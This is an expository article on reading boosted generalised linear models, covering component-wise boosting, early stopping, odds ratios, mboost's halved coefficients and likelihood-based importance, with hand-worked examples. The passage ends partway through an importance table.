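# Reading boosted generalised linear models directly, compared with explaining black-box learners after the fact

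## Regression models, boosting and two ways to understand a model

A regression model relates an outcome, such as whether a patient has a heart attack, to predictors such as age, smoking and blood pressure. Analysts use these models to predict new cases and to find out which predictors matter and how. A generalised linear model (GLM) serves both purposes, because it calculates the expected outcome from a weighted sum of the predictors, and analysts can read the weights directly. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks can follow more complicated patterns, but they are too complex to understand by inspection, so analysts usually run a second calculation to find out how such a model uses its predictors. Boosted GLMs come from the same machine-learning tradition as boosted trees, but the fitted model is still a regression equation.

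### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is the GLM for an outcome that either happens or does not. Write p for the probability that it happens. The odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, here −1.39. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while log-odds can take any value at all, which is why a weighted sum fits them comfortably:

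log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

The right-hand side is the linear predictor. Each coefficient β gives the change in the log-odds when its predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A coefficient of 0.69, for instance, doubles the odds.

Choosing the coefficients requires a measure of fit, usually the log-likelihood. This is a sum over everyone in the data. Each person who had the outcome contributes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to it, and each person who did not contributes the logarithm of one minus that probability. If the outcome happened and the model gave it a probability of 0.8, the contribution is −0.22; if the model gave it only 0.1, the contribution is −2.30. Ordinary logistic regression picks the coefficients that bring the total as close to zero as possible. Boosting uses the negative of this total as a loss to reduce.

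The weighted sum is readable because each predictor has one term, which adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever values the other predictors take. A model with ten predictors therefore has ten coefficients and an intercept to read.

Now compare a regression tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns one number to each final group, or leaf. In a deep tree the question about blood pressure may come up only for non-smokers over sixty, so the contribution of blood pressure depends on the answers to other questions. Add up a thousand such trees, and ten extra points of blood pressure shift the prediction by one amount for one patient and by a different amount for the next. Every split is on file, but there are far too many of them to hold in mind. This is the main sense of "black box" in Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High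 Stakes Decisions*: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend. (Rudin also counts proprietary models, whose owners keep the formula secret. Those raise a different problem.)

### Boosting one predictor at a time

Boosting builds a model in many small steps. Component-wise boosting is the version that produces a GLM, and *Model-based Boosting in R* (Hofner, Mayr and colleagues, 2012) explains it for users of mboost, the main software package for the method. It combines base-learners, which in a boosted GLM are straight-line regressions, one for each predictor.

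1. Start from a constant: everyone gets the log-odds of the overall rate in the data.
2. For each person, compute the negative gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and strength of the push that would improve that person's fit fastest.
3. Fit every base-learner separately to these numbers by least squares.
4. Keep only the base-learner that fits best, and add a small fraction of its fit, typically a tenth, to the linear predictor.
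5. Go back to step 2 with the updated model, and stop after a chosen number of steps, the stopping iteration.

For a person with log-odds f and outcome y (1 or 0), the loss is log(1 + eᶠ) − yf. Its slope in f is p − y, where p is the current fitted probability, so the negative gradient in step 2 is y − p. With a continuous outcome and squared error, the same step gives the ordinary residuals, so boosting repeatedly fits the residuals.

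Step 4 keeps the model readable. If the winning base-learner is a line in predictor j with slope b, the update changes only one coefficient, from βⱼ to βⱼ + 0.1b. A sum of straight lines in the same predictor is another straight line, so after 500 steps the model is still a logistic regression with at most one coefficient per predictor. Hofner and colleagues say that users can interpret it essentially as they would an ordinary logistic regression.

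The base-learners have no intercept, so the software has to centre each predictor on its mean. Otherwise the fitted lines pass through the origin, where there may be no data, and can miss a real effect. Also, mboost works internally with half the log-odds, so users have to double its logistic coefficients before comparing them with those from standard software.

### Why stopping early selects and shrinks

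An invented example shows what the stopping iteration does. Of 100 patients, 30 had the outcome. Forty patients smoke, and 20 of them had the outcome, compared with 10 of the 60 non-smokers. Fifty patients have high blood pressure, and 18 of them had the outcome, compared with 12 of the other 50. Half of the smokers have high blood pressure. Ordinary logistic regression on each predictor alone gives a coefficient of 1.61 for smoking and 0.58 for high blood pressure.

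Boosting starts everyone at a probability of 0.3. The negative gradient is then 0.7 for the 30 patients with the outcome and −0.3 for the rest. The best line for smoking has a slope of 0.33 and the best line for blood pressure a slope of 0.12. Smoking fits better, so boosting selects it and raises its coefficient from zero to 0.033. Boosting keeps selecting smoking for about 46 steps, adding slightly less each time because there is less left for smoking to explain. By then the coefficient is near 0.98, and the remaining pattern for smoking is as weak as the one for blood pressure. Blood pressure then enters the model for the first time.

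If the analyst stops at step 40, smoking has a coefficient of about 0.90 and blood pressure has a coefficient of exactly zero. Early stopping produces both selection and shrinkage because coefficients start at zero and grow slowly, beginning with the strongest predictor. With thousands more steps, both coefficients would approach the values from an ordinary logistic regression that fits them together. A zero in a boosted GLM therefore means that the algorithm had not yet selected the variable when it stopped, which doesn't show that the variable has no effect.

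Boosting is stopped short of the best fit to the data at hand because late steps mostly fit noise. Stopping early gives smaller coefficients, which are somewhat biased towards zero but vary less from sample to sample, and this usually improves predictions for new cases. Cross-validation is used to choose when to stop. It fits the model on part of the data, measures the loss on the remainder after every step, repeats this over many such splits, and selects the step with the lowest average loss. An alternative is a formula such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises the fit for complexity, but Hofner and colleagues advise against it because it tends to stop far too late.

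The body-fat data used in much of this literature, with nine predictors measured on 71 German women, show that stopping boosting earlier can leave fewer predictors in the model. Bühlmann and Hothorn (2007), in *Boosting Algorithms*, fitted a linear model that used eight of the nine predictors after 100 steps. A corrected AIC put the best stopping point at 45 steps, close to the 44 or so that resampling suggested, and the model at that point used seven predictors, leaving out elbow breadth. Hofner and colleagues fitted a smooth curve for each predictor instead of a line. Cross-validation chose 30 steps, at which the model used six predictors, whereas at 1,000 steps it used all nine.

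Selection matters more when predictors outnumber cases, since ordinary regression then has no unique answer. Bühlmann and Hothorn ran 100 boosting steps on data from 49 breast tumours, with 7,129 gene measurements each, and selected 33 genes. Boosting gives results similar to those of the lasso, a regression method that penalises the total size of the coefficients, and with tiny steps the two methods give nearly the same answers in some settings. Boosting has no penalty term, but stopping early serves the same purpose. Mayr, Hofner and colleagues (2017) caution in *An update on statistical boosting in biomedicine* that models tuned for prediction in this way often still contain many predictors.

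### The same algorithm with trees

The five steps don't require straight lines. Using regression trees instead, each of which may split on any predictor, turns the procedure into gradient-boosted trees, the method behind popular packages such as XGBoost. The loss, gradient and small steps can stay the same, but the model is then a sum of trees and has their complexity.

The complexity of a boosted tree model depends on the size of its trees. Bühlmann and Hothorn point out that stumps, which are trees with a single split, still give an additive model, with a separate function for each predictor, because each stump uses only one predictor. A tree with eight leaves has seven splits and can combine up to seven predictors. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model made from small boosted trees, is therefore readable, while models built from larger trees are not. The mboost function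 for larger trees is called "blackboost".

### Where boosting came from

*The Evolution of Boosting Algorithms* (Mayr, Binder and colleagues, 2014) traces the history of boosting, which began with the theoretical question of whether a rule that classifies only slightly better than a coin flip can be turned into an accurate one. Robert Schapire and Yoav Freund showed that it can, and in the 1990s they produced AdaBoost, the first practical version. AdaBoost trains a simple classifier, gives more weight to the cases that the classifier got wrong, and trains another, repeating this for many rounds. It then combines the classifiers by a vote in which the more accurate ones count for more. Leo Breiman later noticed that this was a form of gradient descent. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive logistic regression*, explained boosting through additive modelling and maximum likelihood,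 and Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, developed gradient boosting with regression trees. In the 2000s statisticians, including Peter Bühlmann and Torsten Hothorn, used the same method to estimate ordinary regression models, which is now known as statistical boosting.

*Comment* (2007), a published response to Bühlmann and Hothorn, called the statistical view of boosting fruitful but warned that it had also spread some possibly mistaken ideas about why boosting works. That dispute is about why boosting predicts well, and it does not affect the fact that a sum of linear functions is still linear.

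Friedman also described boosted trees as interpretable and supplied tools for interpreting them. He had in mind calculations on the finished model, which is the second of the two ways to understand a model.

### Readable models or explained ones

A post-hoc explanation is calculated after a model is fitted and summarises how the model's predictions depend on its inputs. The best-known kinds are Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the predictors, and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one predictor. The alternative is to build a model that a person can understand from its form. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction for a newer class of black-box learner, pretrained networks that take a whole labelled dataset as context when making a prediction.

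Rudin argues for readable models in high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical care. Part of her argument is that complex and simple methods often perform almost equally well when the data are structured and sensibly prepared and the predictors are meaningful. She cites a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, in which algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the results and then repairing the data brought significant gains.

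The other part of Rudin's argument is about faithfulness. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would already be a readable model and the black box would be redundant, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so an approximation can track the scores well while using a predictor that COMPAS may not use.

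In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) argue for using the most accurate model and then explaining it. Boosted trees beat both linear models and neural networks on their three medical datasets, which covered mortality, kidney disease and the length of hospital procedures. They also argue that a simple model can mislead because it is simple. They took real patient records, simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and made the effect of body mass index increasingly curved. A lasso logistic regression began to give weight to predictors that played no part in the outcome, because these helped it approximate the curve. Its coefficients were easy to read but misleading about which predictors mattered. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that boosted trees can be preferable even where the linear model is just as accurate.

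That is a serious objection to straight lines but a weaker one to readable models in general, because an additive model with a smooth curve for body mass index could fit the same bend and remain readable. The additive model would also fail if the effect of body mass index depended on age and the analyst had not allowed for that.

Rudin's faithfulness argument needs to be narrowed in a similar way. Lundberg and colleagues compute exact Shapley values for trees rather than building an imitation of the model, and for each prediction these values add up to the model's output. An exact summary can be incomplete without being false, and Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions". But many explainers only estimate their summaries. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied one general-purpose Shapley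 estimator to a readable model whose true ranking of predictors was known. Agreement between the estimated and true rankings was 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500, where 1 means identical rankings.

*Improving Explanations* (2026) says it is contentious whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. According to *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), most practitioners still prefer post-hoc explanation because they assume the trade-off is unavoidable, although it need not exist for tabular data. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, thinks it is a mistake to choose between readable models and post-hoc explanation, since readable models benefit from explanation too. He points to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly the same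 regression line but very different scatter plots. Someone who reads only the fitted line cannot tell that in three of the four it describes the data badly or depends on a single point.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation, however accurate and faithful, do not together show that the world works as the model does. Evidence about mechanism has to come from elsewhere, such as an experiment or an established theory. They are writing about opaque models with explanations attached, but much the same applies to the coefficients in a boosted GLM. The coefficient for smoking, for example, shows exactly how the model uses smoking, but not whether smoking causes the outcome.

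## Coefficients, odds ratios and partial effects

Each coefficient in a boosted GLM is a running total. Write bₘ for the slope of the line that won at step m, and ν for the step length, the small fraction by which boosting scales every update. After the last step, the coefficient of predictor j is

βⱼ = ν × (the sum of bₘ over all steps at which predictor j won)

The order of the updates doesn't matter: two runs that reach the same totals by different routes end in the same regression equation.

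Hofner and colleagues compare the totals with ordinary least squares coefficients for three predictors from the body-fat data: hip circumference, knee breadth and a composite of skinfold measurements. The least squares coefficients are 0.5115, 1.9020 and 8.910, and the totals after 100 boosting steps are nearly the same, at 0.5115, 1.9005 and 8.907.

### Why the exponential of a coefficient is an odds ratio

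If two people differ only on predictor j, with the first one unit higher, their linear predictors differ only in the term for j. Their log-odds therefore differ by exactly βⱼ. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the first person's odds are e^βⱼ times the second's. This factor, the odds ratio, doesn't depend on the values the two people share, which Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski (2018) count as one of its attractions in *Odds Ratios*, a guide for readers of medical research.

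An odds ratio depends on the size of the change it describes. A coefficient of 0.05 per year of age gives an odds ratio of exp(0.05) ≈ 1.05 for one year and exp(10 × 0.05) ≈ 1.65 for ten years.

The meaning of a coefficient also depends on the loss function used in boosting. With counts and a logarithmic link, the exponential of a coefficient is a ratio of expected counts. With squared error, the coefficient itself is a difference in the average outcome. With absolute error, it is a difference in the median, which can be quite different. When Hofner and colleagues refitted the three-predictor model for the median, the coefficient for knee breadth fell from 1.90 to 0.77, while the one for hip circumference barely changed.

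### Six updates worked through

An invented dataset, small enough to boost by hand, has 400 people split equally among the four combinations of two yes/no predictors, A and B. The outcome occurred in 20% of those with neither, 30% of those with B only, 50% of those with A only, and 60% of those with both. Centring turns "no" into −0.5 and "yes" into 0.5. A step length of 1 instead of the usual 0.1 keeps the arithmetic short.

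In all, 160 of the 400 people had the outcome, so the model starts everyone at a probability of 0.4, or log-odds of −0.405. It therefore predicts 80 outcomes among the 200 people with A and 80 among the 200 without. The people with A had 110 outcomes, so their negative gradients add up to 30. Those without A had 50, so theirs add up to −30.

The least-squares slope is the sum of predictor times gradient, divided by the sum of the squared predictor. For A, the first sum is 0.5 × 30 + (−0.5) × (−30) = 30 and the second is 400 × 0.25 = 100, so the slope is 0.30. The same calculation for B gives 0.10. Both predictors have the same spread, so the steeper line fits better and the first update changes A's coefficient.

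At every step, the slope for A equals the observed gap in outcome rates between people with and without A (0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30) minus the gap between their fitted probabilities. Each update to A's coefficient widens the fitted gap, so the next slope is smaller. The slope for B stays at 0.10 until B enters the model.

| Step | Fitted probability without A | Fitted probability with A | Slope for A | Slope for B | Updated | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B |
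|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A | 0.300 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.436 | 0.228 | 0.100 | A | 0.528 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.339 | 0.465 | 0.174 | 0.100 | A | 0.702 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.319 | 0.486 | 0.133 | 0.100 | A | 0.835 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.305 | 0.503 | 0.102 | 0.100 | A | 0.937 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.294 | 0.516 | 0.079 | 0.100 | B | 0.937 | 0.100 |

The fitted probabilities are those before the update. After six steps, the odds ratios are e^0.937 = 2.55 for A and e^0.100 = 1.11 for B. A seventh update would go back to A, whose slope is then 0.079, compared with 0.077 for B.

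Ordinary logistic regression, fitted by full maximum likelihood, gives coefficients of 1.315 for A and 0.463 for B, or odds ratios of 3.73 and 1.59. The boosted model, stopped after six steps, keeps 71% of A's coefficient but only 22% of B's, because the weaker predictor enters late. This uneven shrinkage distorts comparisons between the predictors. A's coefficient is more than nine times B's in the boosted model, but less than three times B's in the full fit.

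| Group | Observed rate | Boosted, six steps | Full maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.200 | 0.284 | 0.207 |
| B only | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.293 |
| A only | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.493 |
| Both | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.607 |

The boosted model's errors are largest in the two extreme groups, where it pulls predictions towards the overall rate of 40%. The full fit isn't exact either, because it uses a single odds ratio for A, while in the data that ratio is 4.0 among people without B and 3.5 among people with B.

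### Reading the numbers that mboost prints

By default, mboost works with half the log-odds, so it would print coefficients of 0.469 and 0.050 for the six-step model. The correct odds ratio is the exponential of twice the printed coefficient. A user who forgets to double gets 1.60 for A instead of 2.55. The mistake is easy to miss because the wrong odds ratio, which is the square root of the correct one, looks reasonable.

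The *mboost* manual for version 2.9 (Hothorn, Buehlmann and colleagues, 2024) still gives halved coefficients as the default, but it also documents a setting, `Binomial(type = "glm")`, that produces coefficients of the usual size. Predicted probabilities are correct under either setting, because the software does any doubling needed before it converts log-odds to probabilities. Readers can therefore check whether a model's coefficients are halved by calculating one person's probability by hand and comparing it with the package's prediction.

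Halving the coefficients also speeds up the fit. With the loss as Hofner and colleagues write it, the negative gradient is 2(y − p) instead of y − p, and each unit added to the coefficient counts as two units of log-odds. A step length of 0.1 therefore moves the log-odds as far as a step length of 0.4 would on the ordinary scale. The two versions agree when run to convergence but differ after the same number of steps, so a stopping iteration chosen under one setting shouldn't be used for the other.

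Centring the predictors changes the intercept but not the slopes. The intercept in the original units is the centred intercept minus the sum of each coefficient times its predictor's mean. In the example this is −0.405 − 0.937 × 0.5 − 0.100 × 0.5 = −0.924. The centred intercept, −0.405, is the log-odds for someone at the average of both predictors (a probability of 40%), and −0.924 is the log-odds for someone with neither A nor B (28%).

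Published results for the body-fat data show how confusing this can be. Bühlmann and Hothorn report the same slopes as Hofner and colleagues for the 100-step linear model with nine candidate predictors, but Bühlmann and Hothorn give an intercept of 0 and Hofner and colleagues give −98.8. In both cases, the software stores the average body fat of 30.78 separately as an offset, which the user has to add. Adding it to −98.8 gives −68.0, the intercept in original units. This is the predicted body fat of a woman whose every measurement is zero, so it has no useful interpretation, but it is needed to calculate predictions.

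### Categories and interactions

For a predictor with several categories, such as region, the software makes a yes/no column for every category except one, the reference. In a logistic model, the exponential of each coefficient is the odds ratio for that category against the reference. The odds ratio between two other categories is the exponential of the difference between their coefficients. Hofner and colleagues illustrate categorical base-learners with a four-level variable whose true effects are 0, −1, 0.5 and 3. If these effects were on the log-odds scale, the odds ratios against the first level would be 0.37, 1.65 and 20.1, and the odds ratio for the fourth level against the second would be e⁴, or about 55.

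The standard function for boosted GLMs, glmboost, treats each dummy column of a categorical variable, such as region, as a separate predictor. It can update one region's coefficient and leave another's at zero, which merges the second region with the reference. The choice of reference can therefore change the fitted model somewhat, which doesn't happen in ordinary logistic regression. The alternative is to make the whole variable one base-learner, so that boosting updates all its categories together or none of them.

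The same idea extends to groups of related variables. Obster, Heumann and colleagues (2023), in *Using interpretable boosting algorithms for modeling environmental and agricultural data*, modelled the financial vulnerability of 801 fruit farmers in Chile and Tunisia. In one of their models, boosting could select single survey questions or whole groups of them, such as four about the farmer's experience of climate change. They describe getting an odds ratio for a base-learner by first adding up its contributions to the linear predictor. In a model like this, however, a question can belong to two base-learners, its own and its group's. Its effect is then the sum of both, so an odds ratio from one base-learner gives only part of it.

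Their study also shows why it is worth checking first how the outcome is coded. The modelled event is that a farmer is *not* vulnerable, so an odds ratio above 1 means lower odds of vulnerability.

An interaction lets the effect of one predictor depend on another. Modellers usually add the product of the two predictors as another column with its own coefficient, γ. The log-odds for A then change by β_A when B is 0 and by β_A + γ when B is 1, so the reader needs two odds ratios for A instead of one. In the 400-person data, γ would be log(3.5/4.0) = −0.134, but A raises the outcome rate by 30 percentage points whether or not a person has B. The data therefore have an interaction on the odds scale and none on the probability scale, so a non-zero γ is not by itself evidence that two causes physically work together.

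If a model includes the product of A and B, β_A is the effect of A when B equals zero. Centring B before multiplying makes β_A the effect of A at the average of B, so centring changes this slope.

Boosting can also select an interaction without selecting either of its variables, which makes the model awkward to read. When Obster and colleagues included 1,366 interaction terms as candidates alongside the single variables, the fitted models contained only interactions. They got more readable models by boosting the single variables first and the interactions afterwards. To plot the interactions, they fitted a separate ordinary logistic regression for each one. Those plots are useful descriptions of the data, but they don't show the partial effects of the boosted model, which adjusts for many other variables.

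### When the partial effect is a curve

A straight line in the linear predictor gives the same odds ratio for each extra unit, whether age goes from 30 to 31 or from 80 to 81. An additive model drops that restriction. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where each f is a function of one predictor, and that function is the predictor's partial effect. In a boosted GLM every f is a line. With spline base-learners, which fit smooth curves from short polynomial pieces, every update adds a curve in one predictor to the curve already there, and the total is again one curve in that predictor. Hofner and colleagues recommend base-learners that allow only mild bends, since repeated selection lets the total become as flexible as the data require.

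They also describe using boosting to determine whether a predictor needs a curve. The analyst enters the straight-line part of the predictor's effect and the deviation from that line as separate base-learners. If boosting selects only the line, the predictor has a single odds ratio. If it selects both, the partial effect is their sum.

The odds ratio between two values a and b of a predictor is e^(f(b) − f(a)), so a curve has no single odds ratio. The overall height of the curve is arbitrary, because adding a constant to one function and subtracting it from α changes no prediction. Bühlmann and Hothorn fix the height by making each function average zero over the data, so a value of 0.4 means that the predictor contributes 0.4 more to the log-odds than it does on average.

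Chang (2026), in *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification*, points out that a coefficient would hide thresholds, effects that level off, and effects that fall and then rise. Someone studying Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, for example, would want to know which of these shapes an acoustic feature has. Chang describes each curve as the change in log-odds with the other variables held at their observed distribution. That condition is unnecessary in an additive model, because the curve on the log-odds scale is the same wherever the other variables are held.

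The curve still depends on which other predictors are in the model. For the body-fat data, Bühlmann and Hothorn allowed all nine predictors and saw slight bending mainly in knee breadth, while Hofner and colleagues used three and saw it mainly at high values of hip circumference. The data cover 71 women, few of them at the extremes, so neither bend is very reliable.

#### Explainable boosting machines

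In an EBM, each function is a sum of small trees. Suppose one tree lowers the log-odds by 0.2 below age 50 and raises them by 0.2 above it, and a second tree lowers them by 0.1 below age 65 and raises them by 0.3 above it. The partial effect of age is the sum: −0.3 below 50, 0.1 between 50 and 65, and 0.5 above 65. The odds ratio for age 70 against age 40 is then e^0.8 = 2.23, and for 70 against 60 it is e^0.4 = 1.49. With hundreds of trees, the steps become fine enough to look like a curve, though often a jagged one. The function is flat beyond the last split, whereas a rising straight line would keep rising past the oldest age in the data.

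Standard EBMs visit the predictors in turn and give each one a small update, so every predictor ends up with a curve. Component-wise boosting instead selects predictors by updating only the best one at each step. Many EBMs also include a few functions of two predictors, which appear as coloured surfaces instead of curves. Chang regards these as harder to communicate, but the log-odds for any person are still the sum of values read off the plots.

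### From log-odds to probabilities

Most people want to know how much a predictor changes the probability, which requires converting the log-odds. In the six-step model, someone with an average value of B has log-odds of −0.874 without A and 0.063 with A. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts these to probabilities of 29.4% and 51.6%, a difference of 22 percentage points.

On the probability scale, a predictor's effect does depend on where the other predictors are held. The same odds ratio of 2.55 would take someone from 2% to 5%, or from 90% to 96%. For a small change in a predictor, the probability changes by about β × p × (1 − p) per unit, which is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards both ends. A straight line on the log-odds scale therefore becomes an S-shaped curve in a plot of probabilities. The conversion alone makes the curve level off at the top, so the levelling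 off isn't evidence that the model has found a ceiling.

Obster and colleagues set all other base-learners to their average values. Analysts can instead keep each person's own values for the other predictors, calculate everyone's probability with the predictor of interest set to "yes", average these, and do the same for "no". A partial dependence plot shows this average across the predictor's values.

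The two methods can give noticeably different answers. *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the example of a hypothetical drug trial. Half of the patients are positive for a biomarker, and their success rate is 80% on the drug and 33.3% on placebo. For the biomarker-negative half, the rates are 25% and 4%. Averaging over the patients gives 52.5% on the drug and 18.7% on placebo. Setting the biomarker to its average value on the log-odds scale gives 53.6% and 12.6%, but those figures describe a patient who is half positive, and no such patient exists. When important predictors are yes/no variables, it is usually more sensible to average people's probabilities or to give a separate figure for each real group. In the six-step model the choice makes hardly any difference, because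 the effect of B is so small.

### Shrunken estimates without standard errors

Early stopping shrinks coefficients, so odds ratios usually understate effects. In the worked example, the odds ratio is 2.55, compared with 3.73 in the full fit. When predictors are correlated, estimates can also overstate effects for a while, because a predictor that boosting has chosen may stand in for a related one that it has not. In the body-fat data, the skinfold composite has a coefficient of 8.91 in the three-predictor model but 3.33 when boosting can also choose other composites of skinfold and similar measurements. Both models use the same women, but in the second much of the association has moved to those other composites.

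Unlike ordinary logistic regression, a boosted GLM doesn't give a standard error for each coefficient. Obster and colleagues describe this loss of classical inference as the method's trade-off. An odds ratio of 1.11 might reflect a real but heavily shrunken effect or one lucky update, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. The mboost package has offered bootstrap confidence intervals since its 2.4 series, but intervals around a shrunken estimate have problems of their own.

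### An odds ratio is not a risk ratio

A risk ratio divides one probability by another. In the worked example, it is 51.6 / 29.4 = 1.75, while the odds ratio is 2.55, so reading the odds ratio as "two and a half times as likely" overstates the effect considerably. The two measures are close only when the outcome is rare. Norton and colleagues give three pairs of probabilities with an odds ratio of 2.0: 1% and 0.5%, 50% and 33%, and 80% and 67%. The risk ratios are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2. Norton and colleagues suggest that the difference starts to matter at a baseline risk of about 10%.

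In one real example, drug and device companies made payments to 50.8% of male and 42.6% of female doctors in the United States, which gives an odds ratio of 1.39 but a risk ratio of 1.19. *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials* (2025) reports that trials use the odds ratio more often than any other relative measure, so readers have many chances to mistake it for a risk ratio.

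### Odds ratios change when other predictors enter

Adding a predictor that is unrelated to the existing ones leaves their coefficients the same, apart from chance, in linear regression but not in logistic regression. In the FDA's hypothetical trial, the drug has an odds ratio of 8.0 among both biomarker-positive and biomarker-negative patients, but 4.8 among all patients together. There is no confounding, since both arms contain the same mix of patients. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible, meaning that the figure for a whole population need not be an average of the figures for its parts. The risk difference and the risk ratio are collapsible.

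Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, explain why adding a useful predictor to a logistic regression makes the other coefficients grow. Suppose each person has a continuous score, made up of the predictors weighted by β plus some unexplained variation, and the outcome occurs when the score passes a threshold. The data show only which side of the threshold each person is on, so the size of the unexplained variation, σ, can't be estimated, and logistic regression estimates β/σ. A useful new predictor explains some of the variation, so σ falls and every other coefficient grows even if its β is unchanged. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, adding two independent predictors increased the logistic coefficients of the others but barely changed their average effects on the probability.

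*Rothman diagrams* (2025), a geometric treatment of these measures, finds that adding a predictor unrelated to the one already in the model changes the odds ratio little unless the added predictor is a strong risk factor and the odds ratio is far from 1. The 400-person data, where A and B are unrelated, fit this description. Adding B to a model with A alone moves the odds ratio for A only from 3.67 to 3.73. Adding A, the stronger predictor, to a model with B alone moves the odds ratio for B from 1.52 to 1.59.

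An odds ratio changes more when the added variable is related to the one already in the model. In the study of payments to doctors, the odds ratio for men fell from 1.39 to 1.28 after adjustment for specialty and other factors, probably because men were more common in the specialties that companies pay.

Norton and Dowd argue that there is no single odds ratio to estimate, and that nobody should compare odds ratios across studies or across models with different predictors. The FDA instead treats 8.0 and 4.8 as correct answers to separate questions, one about patients of a given type and the other about the whole population, and asks companies to say beforehand which they mean. The FDA's framing seems better, provided that the model is roughly right and the list of predictors is stated.

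The population figure depends on the mix of patients, and *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) makes this point for analysts who carry results from one population to another. If 80% of the patients in the FDA's example were biomarker-positive instead of half, the odds ratio for everyone together would be 5.9, although nothing would change for any type of patient. Combining data from several periods causes the same problem, according to *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026), because the pooled odds ratio changes with the make-up of the group.

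A boosted GLM answers neither of the FDA's questions neatly, because boosting chooses the predictors and stops with some only partly fitted. The model's odds ratio of 2.55 for A is neither the unadjusted odds ratio (3.67) nor the one adjusted for B (3.73). It is best read as a description of how this model predicts, and not compared with odds ratios from published regressions. Average differences in predicted probability, which Norton and Dowd generally prefer, are easier to compare, although shrinkage affects those too. For A, the model gives a difference of 22 percentage points and the data give 30.

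### Association and cause

Boosting selects predictors by fit alone, so it can't separate a cause from a correlate. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (2025), a review of risk-factor studies in three leading medical journals, found a similar weakness in conventional practice. Most studies used a fixed list, stepwise selection or a preliminary screen of single predictors, and none of these methods accounts for how the variables cause one another. The resulting model can omit a confounder, which is a common cause of the predictor and the outcome, or include a mediator, a variable through which the predictor has its effect. If excess weight leads to heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure, a model containing both will give an odds ratio for weight that understates its total effect.

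Unlike an ordinary regression, a boosted model that is stopped early may adjust only partly for a confounder it includes, because boosting shrinks the confounder's coefficient along with the rest. In the worked example, boosting stopped with B at about a fifth of its full coefficient. If B had been a confounder of A, most of the confounding would have remained, but a reader who saw B among the selected predictors would naturally assume that the odds ratio for A had been adjusted for it.

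## Likelihood-based importance and the selection record

Coefficients are a poor guide to which predictors matter most, because their size depends on units. Measuring age in months instead of years divides its coefficient by twelve but leaves every prediction the same. With boosting, an analyst can avoid this problem by measuring importance as improvement in fit. Each step changes a single base-learner, so a base-learner's importance is the total improvement from the steps that changed it.

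### One credit per step

Write L₀ for the negative log-likelihood of the constant model that boosting starts from, Lₘ for its value after step m, and M for the stopping iteration. The credit of predictor j is

Rⱼ = the sum of (Lₘ₋₁ − Lₘ) over all steps m at which predictor j won

and its importance is Rⱼ / (L₀ − L_M), usually written as a percentage. Strömer, Staerk and colleagues (2022), in *Deselection of Base-Learners for Statistical Boosting*, call Rⱼ the attributable risk reduction, where "risk" means the loss on the data. The `varimp` function in mboost does the same sum.

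The credits add up exactly to the model's total improvement. Each step has one winner, so adding the credits of all predictors counts every step once:

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_{M−1} − L_M) = L₀ − L_M

When the gains in log-likelihood from each boosting step are added up, every value between the first and the last cancels. The percentages therefore total 100, with nothing left over for overlap between predictors. In ordinary regression, shares of explained variance generally don't add up this way when the predictors are correlated.

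In boosted logistic regression, a credit can't be negative at any normal step length, so credits can be given as percentages without the awkwardness that negative values would cause. Let G be the part of the negative gradient's sum of squares that the winning line explains. Because the logistic loss is convex, a step of length ν lowers it by at most νG. Because its curvature, p(1 − p), never exceeds a quarter, the step lowers it by at least ν(1 − ν/8)G. At the usual step length of 0.1, these two limits are about 1% apart. Each step selects the base-learner with the largest G, so boosting in effect picks the largest available credit.

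Other types of outcome are less safe. Hothorn and colleagues warn that the default step length is probably too large for count data, and mboost's plotting function has a special rule for negative credits.

### Importance in the worked example

In the example with 400 people and two yes/no predictors, boosting updated A five times and then B once. The constant model has a negative log-likelihood of 269.20.

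| Step | Updated | Negative log-likelihood after the step | Fall | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 261.28 | 7.92 | 42.7% |
| 2 | A | 256.70 | 4.58 | 24.7% |
| 3 | A | 254.03 | 2.67 | 14.4% |
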